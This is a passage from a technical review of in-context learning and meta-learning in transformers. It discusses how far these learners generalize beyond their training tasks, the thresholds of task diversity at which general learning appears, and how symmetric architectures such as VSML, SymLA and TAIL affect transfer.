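One redesign that did work is a hybrid in which the transformer sees only the inputs and computes 16 features of each, and ridge regression fits the outputs to those features with a fixed formula. The formula guarantees that multiplying the example outputs by any number multiplies the prediction by the same number. The error was 0.0007 at the training scale and only 0.08 at ten times that scale. As in the learned optimizers that transferred best, a hand-designed part handles scale. It helps here because the designers already knew which kind of fitting the problem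 needed.

### Can different training remove the limit?

Naim and colleagues also tried to fix the problem through training. Teaching the model constants and slopes separately raised its error even at the training scale, to 0.11. Longer training helped only up to a point. Changing the order in which different degrees appeared in training, or replacing the simple maps at the transformer's input and output with small networks, changed the size of the errors but not their pattern. Rescaling the outputs in each prompt to a standard size reduced the error far from the training range but raised it nearby, to 0.10 at the training scale.

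A wider training range helped most. A model trained on inputs and coefficients between −5 and 5 had an error of 0.03 for coefficients up to 5 and 1.61 for coefficients up to 10. The second error is about 4% of the size of the outputs, not far from the original model's 2% at twice its own training range. Widening the range thus seems to have made the model fail at larger coefficients rather than prevented the failure.

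Training on larger numbers also made the models less precise. At the original scale, the error was 0.000009 for the original model, 0.01 for the model trained up to 5, and 0.13 for one trained up to 10. Naim, Fouilhé and Asher had described this as a dilemma between generality and precision. A model trained up to 100 had errors above 2,000 everywhere, but this is weak evidence about transformers in general, since the same training settings may not suit such large numbers.

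### New families are a different test

Least squares can fit a line from two points even if its slope is 10, so a model that had learned least squares would pass every test of a wider parameter range. The failures described so far are good evidence that small transformers trained in this way learn a procedure tied to their training range.

A new family of functions (step 3 of the scale) tests whether a model has learned something broader than least squares. A model that fails on a wave, for example, may still have learned least squares perfectly, because least squares with straight lines fails there too.

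Yadlowsky and colleagues tested for this by training on mixtures of function families. When half the training functions were ordinary linear functions and half had only two non-zero weights, the model recognized the family from the examples and did about as well on each kind as a model trained on that kind alone. Models trained on only one kind did badly on the other, even though both kinds are linear.

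Yadlowsky and colleagues trained a model on straight lines and waves and tested it on weighted sums of the two. It predicted well when either part dominated, but erratically when both contributed substantially. They suggest that in-context learning may depend more on what the training data cover than on any general inductive bias of the transformer.

The failures are sometimes more systematic. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*, trained one transformer on linear functions, one on functions of squared inputs, and one on two-layer networks, and tested each on the other two families. Given enough examples, each transformer's error approached that of a function from its own training family fitted to the examples by gradient descent. So a model trained on linear functions behaves on a quadratic problem roughly like the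 best linear fit. A fourth transformer, trained on all three families, did about as well on cubic functions, square roots and other new families as the best of the three single-family transformers.

On this account, transfer to a new family of functions depends on how closely the old family can approximate it, which fits the main successes. Garg and colleagues trained a transformer on two-layer networks and tested it on linear functions. Its error fell from 0.34 after 20 examples to 0.01 after 100, while the error of a two-layer network trained directly on the same examples fell from 0.37 to 0.003. Two-layer networks of this kind can represent any linear function exactly, so the transformer didn't have to go beyond its training family.

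The same applies to a result by Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs*. They trained transformers on functions that take a string of bits and return yes or no. A conjunction returns yes only if certain bits all have required values, such as "bit 2 is on and bit 6 is off." A threshold function counts bits as +1 or −1, flips the signs of some, and returns yes if the sum of a chosen set of them exceeds a threshold $b$. After 69 examples, a transformer trained on threshold functions answered 85.3% of new threshold questions correctly. It got more than 90% right on conjunctions, which it had never trained on.

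This is real transfer, since always answering no scores about 70% and copying the most similar example scores about 81%. But a conjunction is also a threshold function. With nine conditions, for example, the total is 9 when all of them hold and at most 7 otherwise, so $b=8$ works. The thresholds in training ranged only from −3 to 3, so the test is as much like widening the parameter range as introducing a new function family. Bhattamishra and colleagues also note that conjunctions may be easier. Because bits have a fixed size, the test also avoids inputs larger than those in training, which were a major problem with real numbers.

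The transformers failed to learn some families of functions even in training. One such family was parity functions, which return yes if an odd number of certain bits are on. With two relevant bits out of ten, the transformer scored 53.7%, close to guessing, while an ordinary network trained on the same number of examples reached 100%.

Unfamiliar labels are easier to handle than unfamiliar functions. Wang, Wang and colleagues trained transformers to compute a linear function and then look up the matching label among the examples. With enough variety in training, the models could use labels they had not seen before. But they failed when the function was quadratic, even if the right label was in the prompt. The researchers also gave Llama-3-8B, a language model from 2024, a task in which a random linear rule assigned words to ten labels. Llama did little better than chance, although a small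 transformer trained on the task could solve it. A language model that handles invented label names may therefore be applying a familiar rule and copying the names from the prompt.

Training on more families of functions can widen what a model learns. *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* (2023) used functions built from products of two input numbers, with each family using ten of the 55 possible products. Transformers trained on a few of these families did badly on new selections of ten, while those trained on enough of them did equally well on new and old selections. The new selections still drew on the same 55 products, however, so the model was generalizing within one large family. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, report a similar change for linear functions as the training tasks become more diverse.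 *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning* (2025) proves that a simplified transformer trained on weight vectors from a single subspace does not generalize outside it.

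## How many different training tasks does a general learner need?

Training on more families of functions sometimes widens what an in-context learner can do, and several groups have tried to measure how much variety is enough. They fix the kind of problem and vary only the number of training tasks or how widely the tasks are spread.

### Scrambled digits

Kirsch and colleagues made training tasks by scrambling existing image datasets such as MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. For each task they drew a random matrix $A$ and a random reordering $\rho$ of the ten labels, then replaced every image $x$ with $Ax$ and every label $y$ with $\rho(y)$. Every 3 might be labeled 7 in one task and 0 in the next. Multiplying by $A$ mixes all the pixels, so a person would see only noise. A transformer received 100 scrambled images from one task, each followed by its correct label, and had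 to predict each label before it appeared.

The researchers varied the number of tasks made from MNIST and measured how much the transformer's accuracy improved between the first image and the last. With few tasks, it memorized them all, and further examples did not improve its accuracy. With more tasks, it improved as examples arrived, but only on tasks from training, so it was identifying which training task it had been given. With still more tasks, it also improved on new scramblings of MNIST, and even on scramblings of Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing.

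This last change took at least $2^{13}=8{,}192$ tasks, but the number depends on the setup. With a smaller transformer, some runs began to generalize at around 6,000 tasks while others still memorized, and almost none ended up in between. In another experiment, 16,384 tasks were too few. When the tasks came from Fashion-MNIST, the change was much more gradual.

As a control, Kirsch and colleagues trained an ordinary network whose input was a single image, without labeled examples. The number of tasks it could fit grew in proportion to its size. It never handled new tasks, because a single scrambled image doesn't show which label goes with which digit.

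### Results on other images

The main comparison used about 33 million tasks, all made from MNIST. The table gives the accuracy on the 100th image after 99 labeled examples, where guessing would be right about 10% of the time.

| Learner | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | KMNIST (Japanese characters) | CIFAR-10 (photographs) | SVHN (house numbers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 73.7% | 62.2% | 53.4% | 19.4% | 14.6% |
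| VSML | 79.0% | 68.5% | 54.7% | 24.1% | 17.5% |
| Stochastic gradient descent | 70.3% | 50.8% | 37.9% | 14.8% | 10.2% |
| MAML | 53.7% | 48.4% | 36.3% | 17.4% | 11.3% |
| LSTM | 25.4% | 28.1% | 18.1% | 12.1% | 11.1% |

VSML is an in-context learner that reuses a small set of weights throughout the network, and MAML is gradient descent from a meta-learned starting point. The transformer performed nearly as well as VSML without VSML's built-in structure.

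New scramblings of MNIST are step 1 of the transfer-distance scale (new instances). The other datasets are step 3 (a new family with the same inputs and outputs), because the researchers resized all the images to one format. Step 3 transfer worked well for Fashion-MNIST, where a transformer meta-trained on digits did as well as one meta-trained on clothing. It worked less well in the other direction, where a transformer meta-trained on clothing did worse on digits than one meta-trained on digits.

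The win over gradient descent is less impressive than it looks. Kirsch and colleagues tuned that baseline on MNIST, and the best version was a classifier with no hidden layers that made one update per image. Someone with only 99 labeled images would normally train on each of them many times.

The low score on CIFAR-10 seems to come mostly from the raw pixels. Replacing them with features from a network trained on ordinary photographs raised accuracy to about 45%, even though the transformer had been meta-trained only on digits. A plausible explanation is that the transformer compares each new image with the labeled ones and favors the labels of the closest. Random matrices of this kind roughly preserve the distances between images, so this method would work on every training task. It would also work on clothing, but not on photographs, where two pictures of dogs can differ in almost every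 pixel.

### Why memory mattered more than parameter count

The LSTM, a recurrent network, did far worse than the transformer. It had to store everything it learned about a task in a hidden state of size 256. A transformer keeps a record of every earlier example in every layer, so its memory grows in proportion to

$$N_K\times N_L\times N_T$$

where $N_K$ is the size of each record, $N_L$ the number of layers and $N_T$ the length of the sequence. Kirsch and colleagues trained several architectures with different memory sizes, including an LSTM with an enlarged memory. Architectures with equal memory performed about equally well, even when their parameter counts were very different.

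This makes sense for a learner with fixed weights, because extra weights don't let it store more information about the current task. The comparison is imperfect because LSTMs with larger hidden states were also harder to train.

Memory also limits this approach. The transformer learned from about 100 examples, whereas ordinary training often uses millions, and a transformer's computation grows with the square of the sequence length.

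### The loss plateau

More tasks also made meta-training harder. In one run with 65,536 tasks, the loss barely moved for about 35,000 steps and then dropped sharply. During the plateau, the transformer picked up small accidental biases in its training tasks and got slightly worse on new tasks. The plateau grew longer with more tasks and shorter with larger batches. Some transformers were still on the plateau when their runs ended at 50,000 steps, so a learner can fail to generalize because it had too many tasks for the length of its training.

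Making part of the training easier was the most effective remedy for the plateau. Kirsch and colleagues used the same label order for a fixed fraction of each batch, so the transformer could begin by memorizing it. The plateau disappeared, and general learning still followed, even when most of the batch used that order. In their main comparison, they used it for 90% of each batch. They suggest that language may also contain many easy subtasks that help general learning start.

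Training on several kinds of task together can also help. In *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026) reproduced an earlier finding that a transformer leaves the plateau sooner when it trains on several function families together than on any one alone. They also proved a similar result for a simplified transformer, which spends most of its training time learning what the tasks share and then learns the rest quickly. Adding more tasks of one kind, however, can lengthen the plateau.

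### A threshold in linear regression

Nobody knows the best possible learner for images. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) used linear functions, for which the best methods are known. They drew $M$ weight vectors of eight numbers each from a normal distribution and trained transformers only on the functions those vectors define. Each sequence had up to 16 examples with noisy outputs.

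They compared the transformer with two ideal methods. One assumes that only the $M$ listed vectors exist and averages them according to how well each fits the examples:

$$\hat w=\sum_{i=1}^{M}p_i\,w^{(i)},\qquad p_i\propto\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j\big(y_j-w^{(i)\top}x_j\big)^2\Big)$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. This is task identification in its ideal form, and it has the lowest possible training loss. The other is ridge regression,

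$$\hat w=(X^\top X+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^\top y$$

where $X$ and $y$ hold the example inputs and outputs. It is the best method when the true vector can come from anywhere in the bell curve.

With up to about 64 tasks, the transformer behaved like the list method and did badly on new vectors. With more tasks, it moved toward ridge regression. To locate the threshold, Raventós and colleagues trained the transformer on more sequences from the same list. With fewer than $2^{14}$ tasks (16,384), the extra training moved its predictions away from ridge regression. With more than $2^{15}$ (32,768), it moved them closer, even though the list method would have had a lower training loss.

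The researchers tested whether the transformer had simply stored a blurred copy of a long list of vectors. They replaced each vector in the list with a small bell curve of the best possible width. The transformer still did better on new tasks than this blurred list.

The threshold rose only moderately with the number of input dimensions, to roughly $2^{15}$ tasks for 16 dimensions and $2^{16}$ for 32. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) also finds that problems with more input dimensions need a greater variety of training tasks. A smaller transformer had a lower threshold, between $2^{11}$ and $2^{12}$, and making it deeper or wider raised the threshold. Weight decay, which penalizes large weights, lowered the threshold but also made the predictions worse.

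All of this is step 1 transfer, because the new vectors come from the same bell curve as the list. The threshold therefore marks where the transformer stops relying on the list. It doesn't show that the transformer can handle vectors the bell curve rarely produces.

### Does the general solution last?

Later work found similar transitions but disagrees about whether they are permanent. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, replicated the effect in regression, in classification, and in a problem about drawing balls from urns. They describe the choice between the two methods as a trade-off between loss and complexity. In slightly simplified notation, the log odds in favor of the list method are

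$$\eta=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L-\Delta K$$

where $N$ is the number of training steps, $\Delta L$ is how much lower the list method's training loss is, and $\Delta K$ is how much more complex that method is. Early in training the complexity term dominates and the general method wins. As $N$ grows, the lower loss counts for more, and the transformer switches to the list. More tasks make the list longer and delay the switch. With three fitted constants, this model predicted the transformers' outputs very well.

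On this account, a transformer above the threshold may not have trained long enough to switch to the list method. In the urn problem, transformers with many training tasks kept drifting slowly toward that method. This conflicts with Raventós and colleagues' claim that extra training above the threshold only brings the transformer closer to the general method. Raventós and colleagues checked this with runs four times as long and found the same threshold. Wurgaft and colleagues accept that the switch might never happen if the two methods' losses are close enough.

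Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, offer a way to reconcile these results. They trained two-layer transformers on Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. Their transformers had two thresholds:

- Below about 94 chains, the transformer learned to recognize the chains from training and never found the general method, which is to count how often each state has followed the current one.
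- Between about 94 and 7,000 chains, it learned the general method first but lost it with enough further training.
- Above about 7,000 chains, it apparently couldn't store them well enough for recognition to win, so the general method should last.

The lower threshold depends on whether the network learns the counting method faster than it learns to recognize individual chains. When Gibson and colleagues slowed the learning of the counting method, the threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up recognition by telling the network which chain it was reading, the threshold rose tenfold. The upper threshold seems to depend on the network's capacity. Its value is less certain because Gibson and colleagues extrapolated it from how long the general method lasted, and a second estimate gave about 5,000. A capacity limit would also explain why enlarging the small transformer raised the threshold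 in Raventós and colleagues' experiments.

Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, go further and argue that the general method is an unfinished version of the list method. They studied kernel regression, a simpler learner whose features are fixed in advance. As its training data grew, it first learned the average of the training tasks, then something close to ridge regression, and finally the list method. The middle stage depends mainly on simple statistics, such as the tasks' average and their spread in each direction. Finer statistics, which distinguish the individual tasks, matter only later.

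Turnbull and Simon conclude that generalization depends on how closely the distribution of the training tasks resembles a bell curve, not on how many tasks there are. They also tested this on transformers and found that removing the finer statistics substantially delayed memorization, though the number of tasks stayed the same.

The threshold also depends on what the network can represent. For a simplified transformer with linear attention, Lu and colleagues derived a threshold equal to the number of input dimensions. That would be eight tasks for the eight-dimensional problem, not 16,000. According to Turnbull and Simon, such a network cannot represent the list method, so it has much less to unlearn. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) finds that Lu and colleagues' earlier threshold persists when the training tasks have more structure and doesn't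 depend on the test tasks.

### Training on part of a sphere

Goddard and colleagues varied how widely the training tasks were spread. They used linear functions whose weight vectors all have length 1, so each task is a point on a sphere. Training tasks came only from a cap extending up to an angle $\phi$ from one point, the pole. The cap covers half the sphere at $\phi=90^\circ$ and all of it at $180^\circ$. The researchers tested the transformers on tasks from every part of the sphere, including the area opposite the pole.

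With narrow caps, the transformers did well only on tasks inside the cap. Once $\phi$ reached about 120°, they did about equally well everywhere. Noise in the outputs raised this critical angle to about 135°. Both figures are approximate because the researchers increased $\phi$ in steps of 15°. The critical angle stayed about the same for transformers with two, three and ten layers, and for problems with different numbers of dimensions.

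This is step 2 transfer, since the functions are still linear but the weight vectors leave their training range. The training objective does not reward this transfer, because the best possible method for the training tasks rules out vectors outside the cap. Yet transformers trained on caps of 45° or more beat that method on the far side of the sphere. Narrow training also helped when there were few examples. Transformers trained on caps of up to about 90° then beat least squares on tasks inside the cap, because they had learned roughly which vectors were likely.

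The tasks outside the cap are more like the training tasks than the angle suggests. A 120° cap covers 75% of the sphere in three dimensions and about 94% in the ten dimensions used in the main experiments. The 135° cap for the noisy case covers more than 99%. Every vector outside a 120° cap is also the opposite of one well inside it, and reversing a weight vector flips the sign of every output. A transformer could therefore handle all the missing tasks by learning to flip the sign of its prediction when the example outputs change sign. It doesn't learn this automatically, though. With a 90° cap, every missing task is also the opposite of a training task, but the transformers still did worse outside the cap.

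Transformers needed both a wide cap and many training tasks to succeed on new tasks everywhere. In 480 further runs, Goddard and colleagues varied the cap's angle and the number of training tasks, from 4 to 2,048. Transformers trained on too few tasks failed on new ones even inside the cap, while those trained on many tasks from a narrow cap succeeded only inside it.

The variety of the inputs also matters. When the researchers restricted the inputs, rather than the weight vectors, to a cap, they found a less clear transition at about 105°. They suggest that too little input variety may explain why Ahuja and Lopez-Paz's transformers failed on shifted inputs.

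Kwon and colleagues partly explain why a model can transfer beyond its training tasks. They trained a simplified transformer on weight vectors from several low-dimensional subspaces, which are like lines or planes in a larger space. They prove that it can handle any combination of the training directions, even those that never occur in training, but that its error grows as the test vectors tilt away from all of those directions. However, this can't explain the critical angle, because vectors from even a 15° cap can be combined to reach any direction.

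### A count of tasks is not a measure of breadth

We can learn little from the number of training tasks unless we also know how the tasks differ. Naim and colleagues trained transformers on sequences that each came from a freshly drawn polynomial, but the models still failed on polynomials with larger coefficients than those in training.

Magen and Vardi (2025), in *Transformers are almost optimal metalearners for linear classification*, make part of this precise for a simplified transformer. Each of their tasks is to separate two overlapping clouds of points in $d$ dimensions, and the direction that separates the clouds always lies in the same $k$-dimensional subspace. They prove that a number of training tasks of order

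$$\frac{k}{\mathrm{SNR}^2}$$

is enough, where SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, is the distance of each cloud's center from the origin divided by $\sqrt d$. At a fixed SNR, the number of tasks needed depends on how many directions the tasks vary in, and not on the total number of dimensions. After this training, the transformer needs roughly $k/d$ times as many examples of a new task as the best learner that starts from nothing. The guarantee allows the clouds to be closer together or further apart than in training (step 2), but the separating direction must stay in the same subspace.

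Kirsch and colleagues' 33 million tasks differ only in the matrix and the order of the labels. This single kind of variation is well chosen because it makes stored knowledge about particular pixels and labels useless on a new task. The transformer has to rely on how the examples relate to one another, which also works for clothing and Japanese characters. More tasks of this kind would not teach it other kinds of relation. In all these tasks, for example, an image's label depends only on that image, so no number of them would prepare the transformer for a task in which the label also depends on the previous image.

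## Why do weight sharing and symmetry help?

Researchers can build a network that has nowhere to store knowledge about particular pixels and labels, instead of scrambling the training digits to make such knowledge useless. *Meta Learning Backpropagation And Improving It* (Kirsch and Schmidhuber, 2020) did this with VSML (variable shared meta-learning), the in-context learner that slightly outscored the transformer on scrambled digits. The idea came from backpropagation, which already treats all pixels and labels alike.

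### Three symmetries of backpropagation

Take one layer with inputs $x_a$, outputs $y_b$ and weights $w_{ab}$. Leaving out the nonlinear functions between layers, backpropagation computes

$$y_b=\sum_a x_a w_{ab},\qquad \varepsilon_a=\sum_b \delta_b w_{ab},\qquad \Delta w_{ab}=-\alpha\,x_a\,\delta_b$$

Here $\delta_b$ is the error signal that arrives at output $b$, $\varepsilon_a$ is the signal that the layer passes back through input $a$, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Kirsch, Flennerhag and colleagues (2021), in *Introducing Symmetries to Black Box Meta Reinforcement Learning*, identify three symmetries in these equations:

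- Every weight follows the same rule. The change in $w_{ab}$ depends only on the input at one end, the error signal at the other, and a constant.
- The rule works for layers of any size, because $a$ and $b$ can run up to any number without adding anything to the rule.
- The order of the inputs and outputs doesn't matter. Suppose a layer has inputs 1 and 3, a single output with error signal 2, and $\alpha=0.1$. Its two weights change by −0.2 and −0.6. If the inputs swap places, so do the changes. Because the starting weights are random and have the same distribution everywhere, the reordered network learns equally well on average.

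The recurrent meta-learners that Wang's and Duan's groups built have none of these symmetries. In the simplest version, each unit $b$ of the memory follows

$$h_b\leftarrow\sigma\Big(\sum_i z_i\,v_{ib}\Big)$$

where $z$ lists the previous memory, the observation, the last action and its reward, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. The meta-learned weights $v_{ib}$ differ for every $b$, so the outer loop can give each memory unit and each action a rule of its own. The number of inputs and actions is also fixed.

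Suppose a recurrent meta-learner trains on two-armed bandits, and the first arm pays much more than the second on nearly all of them. The meta-learner can then learn to pull the first arm whatever the rewards are. This is close to the best possible behavior in training, but it fails on a bandit whose second arm is better. A symmetric rule has no built-in way to distinguish the arms, so it can come to prefer one only through the rewards it receives on the current bandit.

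### A small recurrent network for every weight

VSML replaces each weight $w_{ab}$ with a small LSTM that has its own state $s_{ab}$. All the LSTMs share the same meta-learned weights. At each step they compute

$$s_{ab}\leftarrow f(s_{ab},\overrightarrow{m}_a,\overleftarrow{m}_b),\qquad \overrightarrow{m}'_b=\sum_a g(s_{ab}),\qquad \overleftarrow{m}'_a=\sum_b h(s_{ab})$$

The forward message $\overrightarrow{m}_a$ comes from input $a$, which in the first layer is a pixel. The backward message $\overleftarrow{m}_b$ comes from output $b$, which in the last layer supplies the error of the previous prediction. The new messages $\overrightarrow{m}'_b$ and $\overleftarrow{m}'_a$ go to the neighboring layers. These sums have the same form as those in backpropagation, so VSML has the same three symmetries, but each message contains eight numbers instead of one, and meta-training determines how the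 LSTMs use them.

About 2,400 meta-learned weights control about 257,200 state values, and only the states change in the inner loop. An ordinary recurrent network has roughly $N^2$ weights for $N$ memory values. Kirsch and Schmidhuber argue that this ratio makes it easy for the weights to store solutions to the training tasks and leaves little memory for learning new ones.

The first experiment tested whether VSML could imitate backpropagation. It trained the LSTMs to keep a weight and a bias in their states, and to update both as backpropagation would in an ordinary network learning to recognize MNIST digits. After this training, VSML could learn just by running forward, without computing gradients.

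| | MNIST digits | Fashion-MNIST clothing |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layer | 90% | 80% |
| One hidden layer of 32 units | 87% | 76% |

Real gradient descent still did better, and small errors in the imitation probably built up in the deeper network. The test shows that the architecture can implement a general learning algorithm, but an outer loop might not find one without help.

Kirsch and Schmidhuber also meta-trained VSML from scratch, with random starting states and sequences of 500 MNIST images shown one at a time. It learned new sequences of digits faster than gradient descent with one update per image. It also learned to classify clothing, though with slightly lower final accuracy than gradient descent. An ordinary recurrent meta-learner did well only on digits. VSML also handled image sizes and numbers of classes that did not appear in meta-training, which most in-context learners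 cannot accept as input. After meta-training on several image datasets, it could also learn whether the sum of a list of random numbers was positive.

VSML seems to have learned something other than gradient descent. When Kirsch and Schmidhuber showed it each digit twice in a row, it almost always classified the digit correctly the second time, whereas gradient descent had learned little after 20 images. But VSML's advantage faded on longer sequences, and gradient descent overtook it in a run of 12,000 images. Like VeLO, VSML did worse on runs much longer than those in meta-training, and none of its symmetries concerns the length of a run.

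### Learning from rewards

SymLA (symmetric learning agents), by Kirsch, Flennerhag and colleagues, is the reinforcement learning version. It uses a single layer of LSTMs, which processes its own messages again at the next step. The observation enters as the forward message and the previous action as the backward message, and every LSTM also receives the latest reward. Evolution strategies adjust the shared weights to increase total reward over a lifetime of several episodes.

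SymLA performed about as well as a recurrent meta-learner on two-armed bandits whose arms were equally good on average, as expected when neither arm is worth favoring in advance. Unlike the recurrent learner, SymLA can also play bandits with a new number of arms, because the experimenter only has to add or remove copies of the same LSTM. The table shows SymLA's regret over 100 pulls, which is the average reward lost compared with always pulling the best arm. The last column is calculated from the payout rates, which were uniformly random between 0 and 1.

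| Tested on | Meta-trained on 8 arms | Meta-trained on 10 | Meta-trained on 12 | Random pulling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 arms | 12 | 14 | 20 | 17 |
| 8 arms | 13 | 13 | 15 | 39 |
| 10 arms | 15 | 15 | 16 | 41 |
| 12 arms | 17 | 17 | 17 | 42 |

SymLA transfers almost perfectly between bandit problems with 8 and 12 arms. On two arms, however, the version trained on 12 does no better than pulling arms at random. A version trained only on two arms learned a more specialized method that transferred poorly to larger numbers of arms. All these versions have the same symmetries, so symmetry alone doesn't make a learner general, even within bandit problems.

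Kirsch and colleagues next meta-trained a separate agent on each of three standard control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), swinging up a two-jointed arm (Acrobot), and driving an underpowered car up a hill (MountainCar). They then shuffled the observations and actions. SymLA performed as well as before, while the recurrent learner failed. SymLA's architecture guarantees that shuffling makes no difference on average, so its performance on the original tasks is more informative. There it roughly matched the recurrent learner, even though the recurrent learner could rely on a fixed order.

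The most ambitious test was at step 4 of the transfer-distance scale (a new family with different inputs and outputs). Kirsch and colleagues meta-trained SymLA to reach targets in a grid world and tested it on CartPole. SymLA's rewards improved with experience on CartPole, but the recurrent learner's did not.

This transfer needed two adjustments. Observations in the grid world are all zeros and ones, whereas CartPole's vary continuously, so the researchers multiplied the observations by a new random matrix in each lifetime. They also made the rewards dense. The grid world rewarded every move toward the target, and CartPole rewarded the agent for how upright and centered the pole was. Frequent rewards make it much easier for an agent to work out which earlier action deserves the credit. The result also covers only one pair of environments, and the researchers report improvement relative to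 a random policy, which shows that the agent learned but not that it mastered the task.

### What the symmetry costs

If SymLA has as many LSTMs as a recurrent learner has weights, it is slower by a factor of $N^2$, where $N$ is the state size of each LSTM. For $N=16$ this factor is 256, although fewer LSTMs may be enough. Meta-training also takes a lot of compute and can get stuck in poor solutions. Kirsch and Schmidhuber used 128 GPUs to train VSML on small images, and found that meta-training gets harder in deeper networks, where more steps separate an input from its feedback.

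A symmetric learner also gives up knowledge that would have been useful. On Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, the test alphabets resemble the training alphabets, and a recurrent meta-learner learned faster than VSML. SymLA has to find out in each lifetime which objects in a grid world are worth collecting, even if the same objects are always worth collecting.

Sharing one rule among all the weights can prevent learning. Pedersen, Plantec and colleagues call this the symmetry dilemma in *Structurally Flexible Neural Networks* (2024). A network whose weights are all equal is symmetric and useless, because every unit in a layer computes the same thing. VSML and SymLA avoid this only because their LSTMs start in different random states. If two LSTMs drift into similar states, the units they feed become similar and send similar messages, which pushes more LSTMs toward similar states.

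To counter this, Pedersen and colleagues gave input, hidden and output units separate rules and removed half the possible connections at random. This keeps the useful symmetry, because only units with the same role need to share a rule. They then evolved one set of 565 shared parameters on CartPole, Acrobot and MountainCar together, with five runs for each design.

| Design | Progress on the three tasks together |
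|---|---|
| Three kinds of unit, random connections | Clear progress on all three |
| One kind of unit, random connections | Modest |
| Three kinds of unit, fully connected | None |
| SymLA | Modest |

Kirsch and colleagues had successfully trained SymLA on each of these tasks separately, so finding a single rule for all three is evidently harder. Symmetry may not be the only reason. Pedersen and colleagues point out that their version of SymLA had relatively few state values, perhaps too few to adapt to several tasks. They also had it always take its top-rated action, because it made no progress when it chose actions at random according to its ratings.

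### Can augmented data do the same job?

VSML differs from a recurrent meta-learner in at least three ways at once: it is symmetric, has far fewer meta-learned weights, and has far more memory. Kirsch and Schmidhuber suggest that encoding the learning algorithm in a few weights might explain some of the generality, and that other ways of restricting the weights might work too.

Data augmentation, or randomly altering the training tasks, can separate symmetry from the other two differences. In the bandit example, if the two arms were swapped on half of the training machines, favoring the first arm would not help a recurrent learner. More generally, if the outer loop randomly shuffles the inputs and outputs of every task and the loss is convex, as squared error is, averaging a learner's predictions over all possible shufflings never increases its expected loss. The averaged learner is symmetric,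 so no asymmetric learner can have a lower expected loss than the best symmetric one. Augmentation therefore rewards symmetry, but the network must still be able to represent a symmetric rule, and training must find it. Augmentation also can't add a third output to a network that has two.

How much augmentation helps depends heavily on the network. When Kirsch and Schmidhuber gave all their learners randomly projected images, VSML transferred slightly better, but the recurrent learner, which had only 16 memory units, and two others with extra memory mechanisms gained little. The transformer that later came close to VSML on scrambled digits had much more memory and no symmetry among pixels or labels. Augmentation can evidently replace most of VSML's built-in structure if the learner has enough memory to use it.

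Pedersen and colleagues found that randomness in training also matters for an architecture designed to be flexible. When they evolved their network with a single fixed pattern of connections, it did much worse with new patterns. The version given a new random pattern in each lifetime handled new patterns and shuffled inputs and outputs. This fits a condition in *Minimal Neural Network Models for Permutation Invariant Agents* (Pedersen and Risi, 2022), which states that for a network to be invariant to reordering, training must not tie any parameter to a particular input. Either sharing parameters or randomizing their positions can meet this condition.

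In *Universal Algorithm-Implicit Learning*, Woerner, Oh and Baumgartner (2026) combined the two approaches in a transformer called TAIL. Existing networks first turn each image, text or sound into a list of features. For each task, TAIL puts these features into randomly chosen positions in a longer list and represents each label by a random entry from a learned dictionary. Its architecture also ignores the order of the examples. Woerner and colleagues meta-trained TAIL only on images, then tested it on other kinds of images and on deciding whether film reviews were positive. They also tried removing the random feature positions, and adding a causal mask, which makes the order of the examples matter by letting each one draw only on earlier ones.

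| Version | Unfamiliar image datasets, 5 examples per class | Film reviews, 5 per class | Film reviews, 1 per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full TAIL | 87.6% | 89.6% | 84.9% |
| Without random feature positions | 83.1% | 87.4% | 66.7% |
| With causal mask | 70.6% | 70.1% | 66.9% |

Random positions made little difference on familiar kinds of images (99.2% against 98.8%) but a large difference on reviews with one example per class. The causal mask hurt performance more in most tests. It also reduces the information each example can use, so not all of the loss is due to the broken symmetry.

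TAIL transferred from images to text, but the text features had already made the task easy. An ordinary linear classifier trained on the same features scored 89.3% with five examples and 85.3% with one, about as well as TAIL's learned procedure. Still, TAIL shows that a transformer can learn a procedure that doesn't depend on which feature is in which position. It also handled tasks with up to 100 classes after training on at most five, because the random labels had trained every entry in the dictionary.

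*Free Random Projection for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Hayase, Collins and Inoue, 2025) compares two ways of augmenting observations with random matrices. The researchers trained agents on several types of small game and control task and tested them on a type they had left out. The usual method multiplies the observations in each training environment by an independent random matrix. The new method instead uses a product of several matrices from a small random stock, so the projections for different environments share factors. On a version of CartPole that hides some of the state, this raised the best average return from 2.90 to 4.08. The gains were smaller on some other tasks, and the comparison favors the new method because the researchers chose the number of factors by its test score on each task. Still, the results suggest that two sets of equally random projections can lead to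 different transfer.

Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2023), in *Towards General-Purpose In-Context Learning Agents*, used a broad range of training environments instead of a symmetric architecture. Their transformer agents learned in context to control simulated robots absent from meta-training, such as the two-legged HalfCheetah. Transfer between environments therefore does not require built-in symmetry, although symmetry may reduce how varied the training tasks need to be.

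Researchers still have to decide which symmetries suit a problem. *MATE* (2026) describes a reinforcement learner whose only memory is a sum over its past experiences, so their order doesn't matter. According to its theoretical analysis, such a sum can keep enough information for the best possible behavior when each task's hidden properties stay fixed. But if the environment's rules changed partway through a task, the learner would need to distinguish recent experiences from old ones, and a plain sum discards that information.

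## Does algorithm distillation learn a reinforcement learning algorithm?

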